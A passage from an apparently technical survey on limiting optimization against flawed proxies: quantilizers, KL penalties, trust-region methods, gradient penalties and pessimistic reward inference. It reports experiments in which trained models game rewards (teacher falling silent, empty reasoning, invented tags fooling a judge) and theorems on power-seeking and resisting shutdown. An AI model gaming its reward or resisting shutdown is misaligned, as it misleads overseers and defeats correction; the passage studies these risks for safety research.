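A base distribution needs a low average hidden cost, enough good actions to be worth selecting, and a practical way to draw samples. The first two have to be judged together. Suppose a fraction $g$ of the base distribution is good enough for the task and a fraction $c$ is catastrophic. To choose good actions reliably, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of about $g$ or less, and at $q = g$ the chance of catastrophe can be as high as $c/g$. If one plan in a thousand works and one in a million is catastrophic, that is 0.1%. If only one plan in a billion works and the catastrophe rate is the same, $c/g$ is greater than 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

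This problem arises in Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II*, which proposes a system that improves its own base distribution. People supply an initial distribution over question-answering systems and a way to score them. A quantilizer picks systems from that distribution, and those systems propose the next round's distribution and scoring rule. Demski worries that many coherent sets of values differ from the intended one, so catastrophic systems may outnumber good ones from the start. The risk also compounds across rounds. With $q=0.1$, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe could grow tenfold each round, leaving no guarantee after six rounds.

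A comment below the post suggests sampling only small changes to the current system and requiring each round to halve the chance of catastrophe. The total chance across all rounds would then stay below twice the first round's. However, each system would have to estimate the risk of its successor, and one bad estimate could make the whole sequence fail.

### Uniform distributions

The simplest base distribution gives every option the same probability and requires no data about people. Its effect depends heavily on what counts as an option. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) remark in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. As with the coffee robot, good actions are too rare under a uniform distribution over movements. They are more common under a uniform distribution over outcomes,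 but that distribution offers little safety.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and a maximizer survives in four of them. A quantilizer with a uniform base and $q=1/2$ picks the best outcome two-thirds of the time and the next best one-third of the time. It is also more likely to survive than die in four of the six cases.

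Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. Suppose one set of outcomes contains $n$ copies of another, which loosely means that it is $n$ times as large. Across all the ways of reshuffling any utility function's values among the outcomes, a quantilizer with a uniform base favours the larger set at least $n$ times as often as it favours the smaller one. The same is true of maximizers, of agents that draw $k$ options and keep the best, and even of agents that minimize utility. They call this tendency power-seeking because staying alive keeps more outcomes within reach.

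Suppose an AI system can bring about 100 outcomes, and its operators switch it off in only one of them. Averaged over all the reshufflings, a quantilizer with a uniform base is switched off 1% of the time, whatever $q$ is. The $1/q$ theorem still holds, but it is useless here because the base distribution already avoids shutdown 99% of the time.

This result does not cover a base distribution that comes from human behaviour, because people do not choose all outcomes equally often. If people nearly always comply when someone asks them to stop, resistance is rare in the base and stays fairly rare after mild selection. The theorem also counts every reshuffling equally, but designers do not pick objectives at random, so we cannot use it to estimate how often a real system would resist shutdown.

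### People and models of people

Recorded human behaviour is the most direct alternative, and it involves little harm that the proxy misses if the people were careful. However, it is difficult to collect enough of it. Carey and a volunteer spent around four hours recording attempts with the one-legged robot, and the top 1% of those is only 38 attempts. There are no recordings for a task that nobody has performed.

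A model trained to imitate people can produce as many samples as we like, including in new situations. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that we have no reason to expect such a model to exceed the abilities of the people it imitates. The paper favours a model that predicts people, which could forecast what more capable people would write if they existed. Even that model could not go beyond what some conceivable human could do. A very accurate model of one person may also put almost all its probability on one action, which leaves a quantilizer little to select from. Varying incidental details, such as the order of a list of options, might make its predictions more varied.

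A pretrained language model is easy to sample and covers a vast range of human writing, including scams and bad advice. Designers can narrow that range with a prompt, but Carey points out in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that the prompt is itself a form of selection. If people would write a given prompt with probability $P$, a continuation can be up to $1/P$ times as likely after the prompt as before it. With a prompt that appears in one in a million texts, the hidden cost could be a million times that of ordinary writing, even before the proxy ranks anything. Carey concludes that the guarantees are very weak. Designers could vouch for the prompted distribution directly, but they would first have to measure its hidden cost.

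### Does danger grow in step with power?

In the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn argues that quantilizing adds little to a generative model, meaning a model that produces samples like its training data. Jermyn imagines asking the model how a good person would accomplish some task. A single sample is about as capable as a random good person, so it is very unlikely to describe a way to take over the world or to solve a problem in quantum chemistry.

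Taking the best of many samples turns up plans that the model rarely produces. The best one might come from a simulated biologist more capable than any alive today, or from a simulated deceptive AI posing as one. Asking for "an extremely capable person" in the prompt has a similar effect. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. Drawing so many samples also takes a lot of computing power, which might be better used on a larger model.

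One reader replied that quantilizers were never meant to be safer than the generative model, only safer than systems that optimize without one. For example, suppose a model writes a working plan once in 1,000 samples and a deceptive one once in a million. With $q=1/1{,}000$, the quantilizer could produce a working plan almost every time and a deceptive one at most once in 1,000. Both probabilities rise by up to a thousandfold, which may be acceptable if working plans were sufficiently more common than deceptive ones in the original model. The reader worried more that the training distribution might itself be unsafe. To reduce the computation required, the reader suggested training a second model on the selected outputs.

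Another reply argued that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden cost has an upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. The $1/q$ theorem requires only that the average cost be finite, but estimating that average from a sample requires some limit on the costs or their spread.

A third proposal was to raise the standard gradually. Designers would train a model on examples labelled with rewards, ask it for outputs in the top 5% of rewards seen so far, and feed those outputs back into training. Jermyn thought this somewhat better than asking for superhuman work at once, but found it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a dangerous model.

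### Actions that people never take

Sometimes a base distribution is unsafe because the people it models often act harmfully. If the charity's staff run the misleading campaign one time in ten, a perfect model of them does so too, and only better demonstrations or filtering would help. Modeling error can also make the distribution unsafe even when the people are safe. The staff might never mislead donors, while a model of them gives that campaign a probability of one in 10,000 because its training data do not rule it out. Auditing the staff would not reveal this problem.

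*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how an optimizer can exploit such a gap. Training an imitator makes the KL divergence of the person from the imitator small, and the usual KL limit keeps the divergence of the agent from the imitator small, but together these don't ensure that the agent stays close to the person. Suppose that human drivers never block the highway ramp and an imitator blocks it 1% of the time. The drivers' divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. If an agent blocks the ramp 10% of the time, its divergence from the imitator is still only 0.14 nats, but its divergence from the drivers is infinite because they never block the ramp.

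Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem persists even for an ideal Bayesian imitator. This imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the person acts, gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs, and updates on everything the person has done. Their argument also assumes that any policy with a nearly maximal proxy score is dangerous.

1. Choose a simple event $E$ that has never happened before.
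2. Take any hypothesis about the person and alter its program so that, once $E$ has happened, it searches for a policy with a proxy score above some high value $v$ and follows it. Before $E$, it acts as the original does.
3. The alteration adds at most $\Delta$ bits to the program, so the altered hypothesis has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the prior weight of the original.
4. Both hypotheses make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so no amount of earlier data changes their relative weight.
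5. When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore gives the high-scoring policy a probability of roughly $2^{-\Delta}$ or more. An agent can follow that policy from then on at a total KL cost of about $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\,\Delta$ nats.

The number of extra bits is

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $\xi$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant for the search code. If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, the cost would be about 69 nats, whether the agent went on to take a hundred actions or a million. With a budget of 7 nats, it could still follow the policy 10% of the time. A quantilizer that ranked whole lifetimes with $q=0.01$ would be far safer, since it could raise the policy's probability only from $2^{-100}$ to $100\times2^{-100}$.

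More data about the person helps very little. It makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

It would be worse to limit total variation distance, which measures the change in probability regardless of how rare an outcome was. Even if the base is a perfect copy of the person, only actions that maximize the proxy become more likely under such a limit.

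The theorem describes an imitator that nobody could build, and it shows that a bad policy exists within the limit, not that training would find it. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model now several generations old. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model scored the positivity of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. A hard cap limited the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

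With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silences were at least as frequent, so a low KL divergence per token is little reassurance.

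A budget of 10 nats is enough for the trained model to always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think that real teachers fall silent in this way less often than that, but they did not measure it. The experiment also does not test whether a behaviour can be simple because it earns a high reward, since silence is simple for other reasons.

### An imitator that defers to a person

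Cohen and colleagues' proposed remedy comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator that keeps every hypothesis that remains plausible enough and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three plausible hypotheses assign probabilities of 0%, 1% and 2% to a driver blocking the ramp. The imitator then blocks the ramp with probability 0% and keeps it open with probability 98%. The remaining 2% of the time, it asks a person what to do.

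If the imitator keeps the true description of the person among its hypotheses, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Keeping more hypotheses reduces the chance of dropping the true one but leads to more requests for help. These requests become rare over time, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum.

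Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. Several separately trained models could stand in for the plausible hypotheses, but where catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on them without a strong argument that they cover all the relevant possibilities. The method also cannot prevent harm that people commonly do, because a faithful imitator would allow it.

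### Tests with language models

Several experiments have tested methods similar to quantilizing on language models. *Quark* (2022) sorts a model's outputs into quantiles by reward and trains the model on them. Training on the top quantile alone raised the reward and reduced toxicity, but made the text much less fluent and varied, possibly because the model overfitted. So if a second model were trained on selected outputs to save compute, as has been suggested, it might not reproduce the distribution it is supposed to copy.

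*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports an experiment that used 1,000 prompts and 12,600 answers to each from the small model Pythia 1.4B. A fixed reward model served as the true objective and labelled the proxies' training data. When the proxy was misleading, the true reward under best-of-$n$ sampling rose to a peak and then fell as $n$ increased. If a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best policy was the base distribution.

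*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the sampling unchanged and corrects the proxy by subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers unlike the model's typical ones. The penalty was trained only on grade-school mathematics problems but was also tested on harder mathematics and general reasoning. Because the approach depends on the penalty being small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, it could catch unusual answers that exploit the proxy but would miss harmful answers that the base model writes often.

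## Trust regions in optimization and reinforcement learning

Quantilizers and KL limits hold an optimizer near a fixed base distribution. An older approach in numerical optimization uses a *trust region*, a neighbourhood of the current solution within which an algorithm relies on an approximate model to choose its next step. This region moves with the search and changes size. Yuan, in *A review of trust region algorithms for optimization*, traces the approach to the Levenberg–Marquardt method for solving nonlinear equations. Reinforcement learning researchers later adopted the idea.

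### The ratio test

Suppose we want to maximize a function $f$ but can examine it only one point at a time. At the current point $x$, the algorithm builds a simple model $m$ that matches the slope and usually the curvature of $f$ there. It finds the step $p$ that maximizes the model without going further than a radius $\Delta$, evaluates $f$ at the new point, and divides the actual gain by the predicted gain:

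$$\rho = \frac{f(x+p)-f(x)}{m(p)-m(0)}.$$

The textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods* gives a standard rule for the radius. If $\rho$ is below 1/4, the algorithm divides the radius by four. If $\rho$ is above 3/4 and the step reached the edge of the region, it doubles the radius. Otherwise the radius stays the same. The algorithm rejects any step that makes the objective worse and tries again from the same point.

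The table shows three steps of a search on $f(x)=3x^2-x^3$, which has a peak of 4 at $x=2$. The search starts at $x=1$ with a radius of 2.

| $x$ | Radius | Step | Predicted gain | Actual gain | $\rho$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −2 | −0.33 | Reject, cut radius to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.375 | 0.92 | Accept, double radius to 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.50 | Accept, keep radius |

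At $x=1$ the curvature is zero, so the model is a straight line with a slope of 3. The model is badly wrong for a step of 2 but nearly right for a step of 0.5. The third step overshoots slightly to 2.25, and a fourth would land at 2.025. The algorithm could check $f$ itself after every step, so nobody had to know in advance where the model would fail.

### Limiting each change of policy

In reinforcement learning, the approximate model is an estimate of how well a new policy would do, based on data from the old policy $\pi$. The *advantage* $A_\pi(s,a)$ is how much more reward an agent can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$ than from following $\pi$ throughout. Averaging the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states the old policy visited gives an estimate of the gain. This estimate can be wrong because the new policy visits different states.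 For example, a car that merges more aggressively may cause traffic jams that never occurred in the old data.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, limited this error by changing the policy a little at a time. Their method, conservative policy iteration, finds a policy $\pi'$ that looks better and follows it only a fraction $\alpha$ of the time:

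$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s).$$

If every policy scores between 0 and $R$, and $\pi'$ has an average advantage of $\mathbb{A}>0$ in the states that $\pi$ visits, then setting $\alpha=(1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ guarantees a gain of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\mathbb{A}=0.04$, the agent follows $\pi'$ in one decision out of 1,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.0002.

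Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), extended the guarantee from mixtures to any change of policy. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the expected total of discounted reward, and let $L_\pi(\tilde\pi)$ be the estimate of $\eta(\tilde\pi)$ that uses the old policy's states. Then

$$\eta(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ L_\pi(\tilde\pi)-C\,\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

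where $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest advantage. The two sides are equal if the policy does not change, so any new policy that raises the right-hand side also raises the total reward.

Small steps are safe because the estimated gain is wrong only if the new policy both reaches different states and acts differently in them. Halving the change in action probabilities therefore cuts the possible error to about a quarter, but cuts the estimated gain only by half.

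The bound is far too conservative to use directly. With $\gamma=0.99$, it cannot guarantee any improvement once the KL divergence in some state exceeds about 0.000013 nats, whatever the rewards are. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit $\delta$ on the average KL divergence and maximizes $L_\pi$ within that limit. This gives up the guarantee that every step improves the policy, although *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves a $\delta$-dependent bound on how much a step can reduce the return.

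Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is simpler. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take the ratio $r$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximize the average of

$$\min\big(r A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the action's estimated advantage, $\epsilon$ is now a setting such as 0.2, and clipping replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. If an action had a probability of 0.5 and went better than expected, the objective rewards raising its probability to 0.6 but no further. If a bad action has become more likely, the minimum keeps the full penalty, so there is still a reason to correct the mistake.

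On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, PPO with clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82. Without any limit on the updates, the average was −0.39. PPO's first update on one of these tasks had a KL divergence of about 0.02, over a thousand times what the TRPO bound could certify with $\gamma=0.99$. Clipping also removes only the incentive to move further from the old policy, so it does not define a formal trust region, as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out.

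Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with an adjustable weight. The weight halves if an update moves the policy less than two-thirds of a target distance, and doubles if it moves the policy more than one and a half times that distance. This resembles the classical radius rule, but the adjustment depends on how far the policy moved, not on whether the predicted gain appeared. The adjustable penalty scored at most 0.74.

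### The reward itself can be wrong

TRPO and PPO guard against errors in estimating the return of a given reward, but they offer no protection if the reward itself is wrong. Applied to the highway, the TRPO theorem guarantees a rise in average speed, whether it comes from smoother merging or a blocked ramp. The same limitation applies to newer algorithms for language models, such as those in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which still start from the TRPO bound.

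The classical ratio test does not help either, unless someone can measure the true objective. Suppose $f$ from the earlier example is the true objective, but the designers have only the proxy $U(x)=3x-1$, which has the same value and slope as $f$ at $x=1$. The algorithm must then check its steps against the proxy. Because the proxy is a straight line, the model fits it perfectly, so $\rho$ is always 1 and the radius doubles after each step.

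| $x$ | Radius of next step | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| 4.5 | 4 | 12.5 | −30.4 |

A single measurement of $f$ at 2.5 would have been enough to reject that step, which is why methods that gradually expand a safe set depend on occasional measurements of the true objective.

A second difficulty is that the region moves with the policy. Even if clipping at 1.2 were a strict cap on the density ratio, it would apply to each update separately, so after 100 updates an action could be $1.2^{100}$, or about 80 million, times as likely as at the start.

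Some newer methods loosen the limit where the reward signal is strongest. *ETR* (elastic trust regions; Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the clipping range grow from 0.2 towards 0.4 for answers that score well above average and for questions that the model gets right about half the time. With the language model Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 47.1% to 51.5%. Loosening the limit this way is sensible when a reliable check decides which answers are correct. A learned reward, however, is most likely to overstate quality where its scores are unusually high, so the same rule could allow the largest steps there.

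### The penalty for leaving a reference model

Training from human feedback usually adds a separate limit that addresses errors in the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) trained a reward model on human judgements and then optimized a language model $\pi$ on

$$U(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\pi_0$ the original model, which stays fixed. On average the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_0$. One of its stated purposes is to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) likewise used it to keep summaries similar to those that the reward model had seen in training. Both projects also used PPO, so they had two limits at once, with PPO's clipping measured from the latest policy and the KL penalty from the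 original one.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, but it can be an earlier checkpoint from the same training. The training code estimates the divergence by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to the generated text.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the KL penalty keeps exploits rare if the reference model rarely produces them and the KL divergence is small. But the penalty depends only on the trained and reference models' probabilities, not on which answers are correct, so it discourages a good but unusual answer as much as an equally unusual exploit. It also does not bound error growth if errors are heavy-tailed.

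The penalty weight $\beta$ is typically small. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) set it to 0.01. At the optimum of the penalized objective, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to the others by $e^{100}$. Training normally stops long before that optimum, so the length of training probably matters as much as the penalty.

The 2019 project had another safeguard, closer to the classical method. In its online version, people judged new samples during training, and the researchers periodically retrained the reward model on these judgments. This rebuilt the approximate model around the current policy with fresh information about the true objective, but it required continual human labelling.

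### Dropping the penalty

Many recent recipes have no reference penalty. They use *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks the result, for example by comparing a final answer with the known solution. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models, gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. It removes the KL term because a model has to move far from its initial state to learn to write long chains of reasoning. It also avoids a learned reward model, which is prone to reward hacking.

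*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained on verifiable rewards without the penalty, and notes that Kimi's developers kept it to stabilize training. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* kept it for the original reason, because a trained model judged the answers and could be biased.

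Evidence is mixed on whether training needs the KL penalty to stay stable. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty made little difference to a small Qwen3 model. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing it easily led to training collapse, which a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent. At that weight, one point of reward offsets 10,000 nats of divergence, so the penalty can hardly keep the policy near its reference. It may stabilize the updates, but it does not mark the region where the proxy is reliable.

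Dropping the penalty makes sense if the check captures the whole goal, because then there is no hidden error to limit. Often the check captures only part of the goal. For example, the visual-reasoning model learned to leave its reasoning section empty and give only an answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model sometimes earned it by repeating the formatting tags.

### Steering towards flat regions

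Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the distance limit with a bias towards regions where the proxy is likely to be accurate. Their idea is that reward hacking often exploits a narrow peak, where a small change to an answer brings a large jump in reward. With $\phi$ for the model's parameters and $J_U(\phi)$ for its average proxy score, the method maximizes

$$J_U(\phi)-\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J_U(\phi)\rVert^2,$$

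where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla_\phi J_U$ measures how steeply the proxy score changes with the parameters, so the penalty favours flatter ground.

The argument that flatness goes with accuracy has three steps.

1. Penalizing the gradient steers training towards wide, flat maxima in the space of parameters.
2. If the proxy is smooth enough, a policy at a flat maximum rarely produces two similar answers with very different proxy scores.
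3. If the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between answers, two answers within a distance $\delta$ differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. Any such pair whose proxy scores differ by more than $K>L\delta$ therefore reveals an error in the proxy.

If a fraction $P$ of the policy's answer pairs has this fault, the proxy's average loss in predicting preferences exceeds the true reward's by at least $2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2P$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Having fewer sharp pairs reduces this source of error, though others may remain.

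The method computes the penalty by taking the gradient twice on the same sampled answers, once at the current parameters and once after a small step along the gradient. In one setup this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it takes to generate the answers.

An experiment on summarizing Reddit posts supports the link between smaller gradients and a more accurate reward model. A strong reward model served as the true objective, and training periodically reset the KL penalty's reference to the current model. After each reset the gradient spiked and then shrank, and as it shrank, the training reward model became more accurate on the policy's current outputs. For a model with 1 billion parameters, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, repeated resets have the same optimum as a weaker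 penalty, but weakening the penalty did not produce the same improvement. Resets made no real difference for one of the four models tested.

The next table compares the explicit gradient penalty with the alternatives. The chat column shows win rates against reference answers for a 3-billion-parameter model. The other columns show accuracy on grade-school math for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with either a rule or a small language model judging correctness.

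| Training | Chat, 3B | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2% | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped when a model judged the outputs but not when a rule did, which fits the pattern in current recipes. Without the penalty, the larger model learned to fool its judge and lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems, even though the judge had access to the correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues saw outputs full of extra brackets and invented tags.

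All of these models are small. In the chat test, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final judgments, so the win rates measure agreement with that model rather than with people. With the most accurate of three reward models, resets did slightly better than the gradient penalty.

The theory also fits language models poorly. It assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise and a true reward that never jumps, but changing one digit can make a correct mathematical answer wrong. The penalty can discourage a steep climb, but it cannot rule out ending at the top of a narrow peak, because the gradient there is zero.

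Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a region where the reward model is flat but wrong, although they did not see this happen. For example, a reward model that scores a response slightly higher for every extra sentence has no sharp peak to avoid, so a small gradient there would be falsely reassuring.

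## Treating the true objective as uncertain in unfamiliar cases

A KL penalty discourages every unusual action by the same rule, whether or not anyone knows its value. Another approach is to identify the cases that the designers' instructions leave open and make the agent cautious only in those. The agent then has to treat the proxy as evidence about the true objective, not as the objective itself.

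### What a reward function reveals

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Alice writes a proxy that works well in a training world of dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered.

Their key assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the training world. Describe a route by a list of features $\phi$, such as the number of squares of each terrain, and suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum $w^\top\phi$. If $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature list of the routes that a robot would take in the training world $\tilde M$ under the proxy weights $\tilde w$, then

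$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over true weights:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies Alice could have written. The training world has no lava, so the lava count is zero on every route and the lava weight has no effect on the exponential or on $Z(w)$. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. The driving example had the same gap, because the value of waiting on the ramp can't be learned from trips by people who never wait there.

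Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the target earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. A four-step route crosses one square of lava, and an eight-step route stays on dirt. The proxy gives lava a weight of zero. Three samples from the posterior give it weights of −20, 0 and 20.

| Route | Lava −20 | Lava 0 | Lava 20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, through lava | −14 | 6 | 26 | 6 | −14 |
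| Long, on dirt | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximizes its average reward over the possible weights drives through the lava. Averaging this way is the same as planning with the average weights, so the uncertainty doesn't change the robot's plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which is the long route.

The same inference can prevent some reward hacking. In one test, two sensors always agree during training, but later one classifies lava as grass and the other classifies it as a target. Because the proxy doesn't indicate which sensor Alice cares about, the cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors identify.

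In simulated grids with 5% lava, these robots entered lava much less often than robots that took the proxy literally, even when they had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each square. Every method did worse when the proxy depended on a terrain classifier, which could classify lava as a target. Such errors misled the literal robots. Inference was harder for the cautious robots because the proxy was no longer a simple weighted sum of what they observed.

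Worst-case planning also avoids unfamiliar things that would be beneficial. The robot would go round the unknown terrain even if it were worth 20 points. Another difficulty is that the worst case depends on where the designers set the zero point of the features. An option whose features are all zero scores zero under every hypothesis, so the robot takes it unless some alternative is better under all of them. In the tests, the zero point that worked best was the average features from the training world, which makes familiar behaviour the default. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) pursued this idea.

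### Pessimism where data are thin

Offline reinforcement learning faces a similar problem, since the agent must learn from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show that a greedy learner can go wrong even with a single choice to make. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and the records include 400 trials of it. Another hundred actions are worth nothing and have one trial each, and every trial adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among these hundred will be about 2.5, so the greedy learner picks that action.

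A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty $\Gamma(a)$ that is larger for actions with fewer trials. Let $V(a)$ be an action's true value, $\hat V(a)$ its estimate, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the one with the highest penalized estimate. If no estimate is off by more than its penalty, then

$$V(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat V(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat V(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\ \ge\ V(a^*)-2\,\Gamma(a^*).$$

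The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best action. In the example, a penalty of $3.5/\sqrt{N}$ for an action with $N$ trials covers all 101 errors with about 95% probability. The penalty is 0.175 for the well-tested action and 3.5 for each of the others, so the learner loses at most 0.35.

For a sequence of choices, the learner works backwards from the last step. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, it scores action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ by adding the estimated immediate reward to the estimated value of what follows, then taking off a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$. Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

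$$2\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The average is over the situations that the best policy visits, so gaps in the records elsewhere do no harm. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of a Bayesian estimate, and no algorithm can improve much on this bound in the worst case.

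Pessimism is not always the best rule. For one-step problems like the example above, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that greedy, optimistic and pessimistic learners all have optimal worst-case guarantees. Pessimism does better when the records often include good actions.

A more serious limitation is that the theory assumes the records contain the true reward plus random noise. If they contain a proxy instead, more data shrinks the penalty but doesn't reduce the proxy's error. For example, data from a million trips past a blocked ramp would give a very precise estimate of average speed, but wouldn't show how far average speed is from the true objective.

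### Coverage in preference learning

Human comparisons between answers do carry information about the true objective, but mostly about answers that the base model often writes. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well such data cover a policy $\pi$ by its average density ratio,

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right]=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

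where $\pi_0$ is the base model. They argue that a chi-squared penalty is a form of pessimism, because the chi-squared divergence limits how far a reward model's error can grow when behaviour shifts.

The penalty also directly limits the optimal policy. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, a penalty of $\beta$ times half the chi-squared divergence lets an answer become at most $1+R/\beta$ times as likely. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.01$, this limit is 101, whereas a KL penalty of the same weight can allow a factor of $e^{100}$.

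Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four possible answers, two of them rare. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the learner may then mistake the bad rare answer for the good one. The table shows the optimal policies for that case with $\beta=0.1$.

| Answer | Base model | True reward | Learned reward | KL policy | Chi-squared policy |
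|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 97% |
| Rare, good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Rare, bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 60% | 3% |
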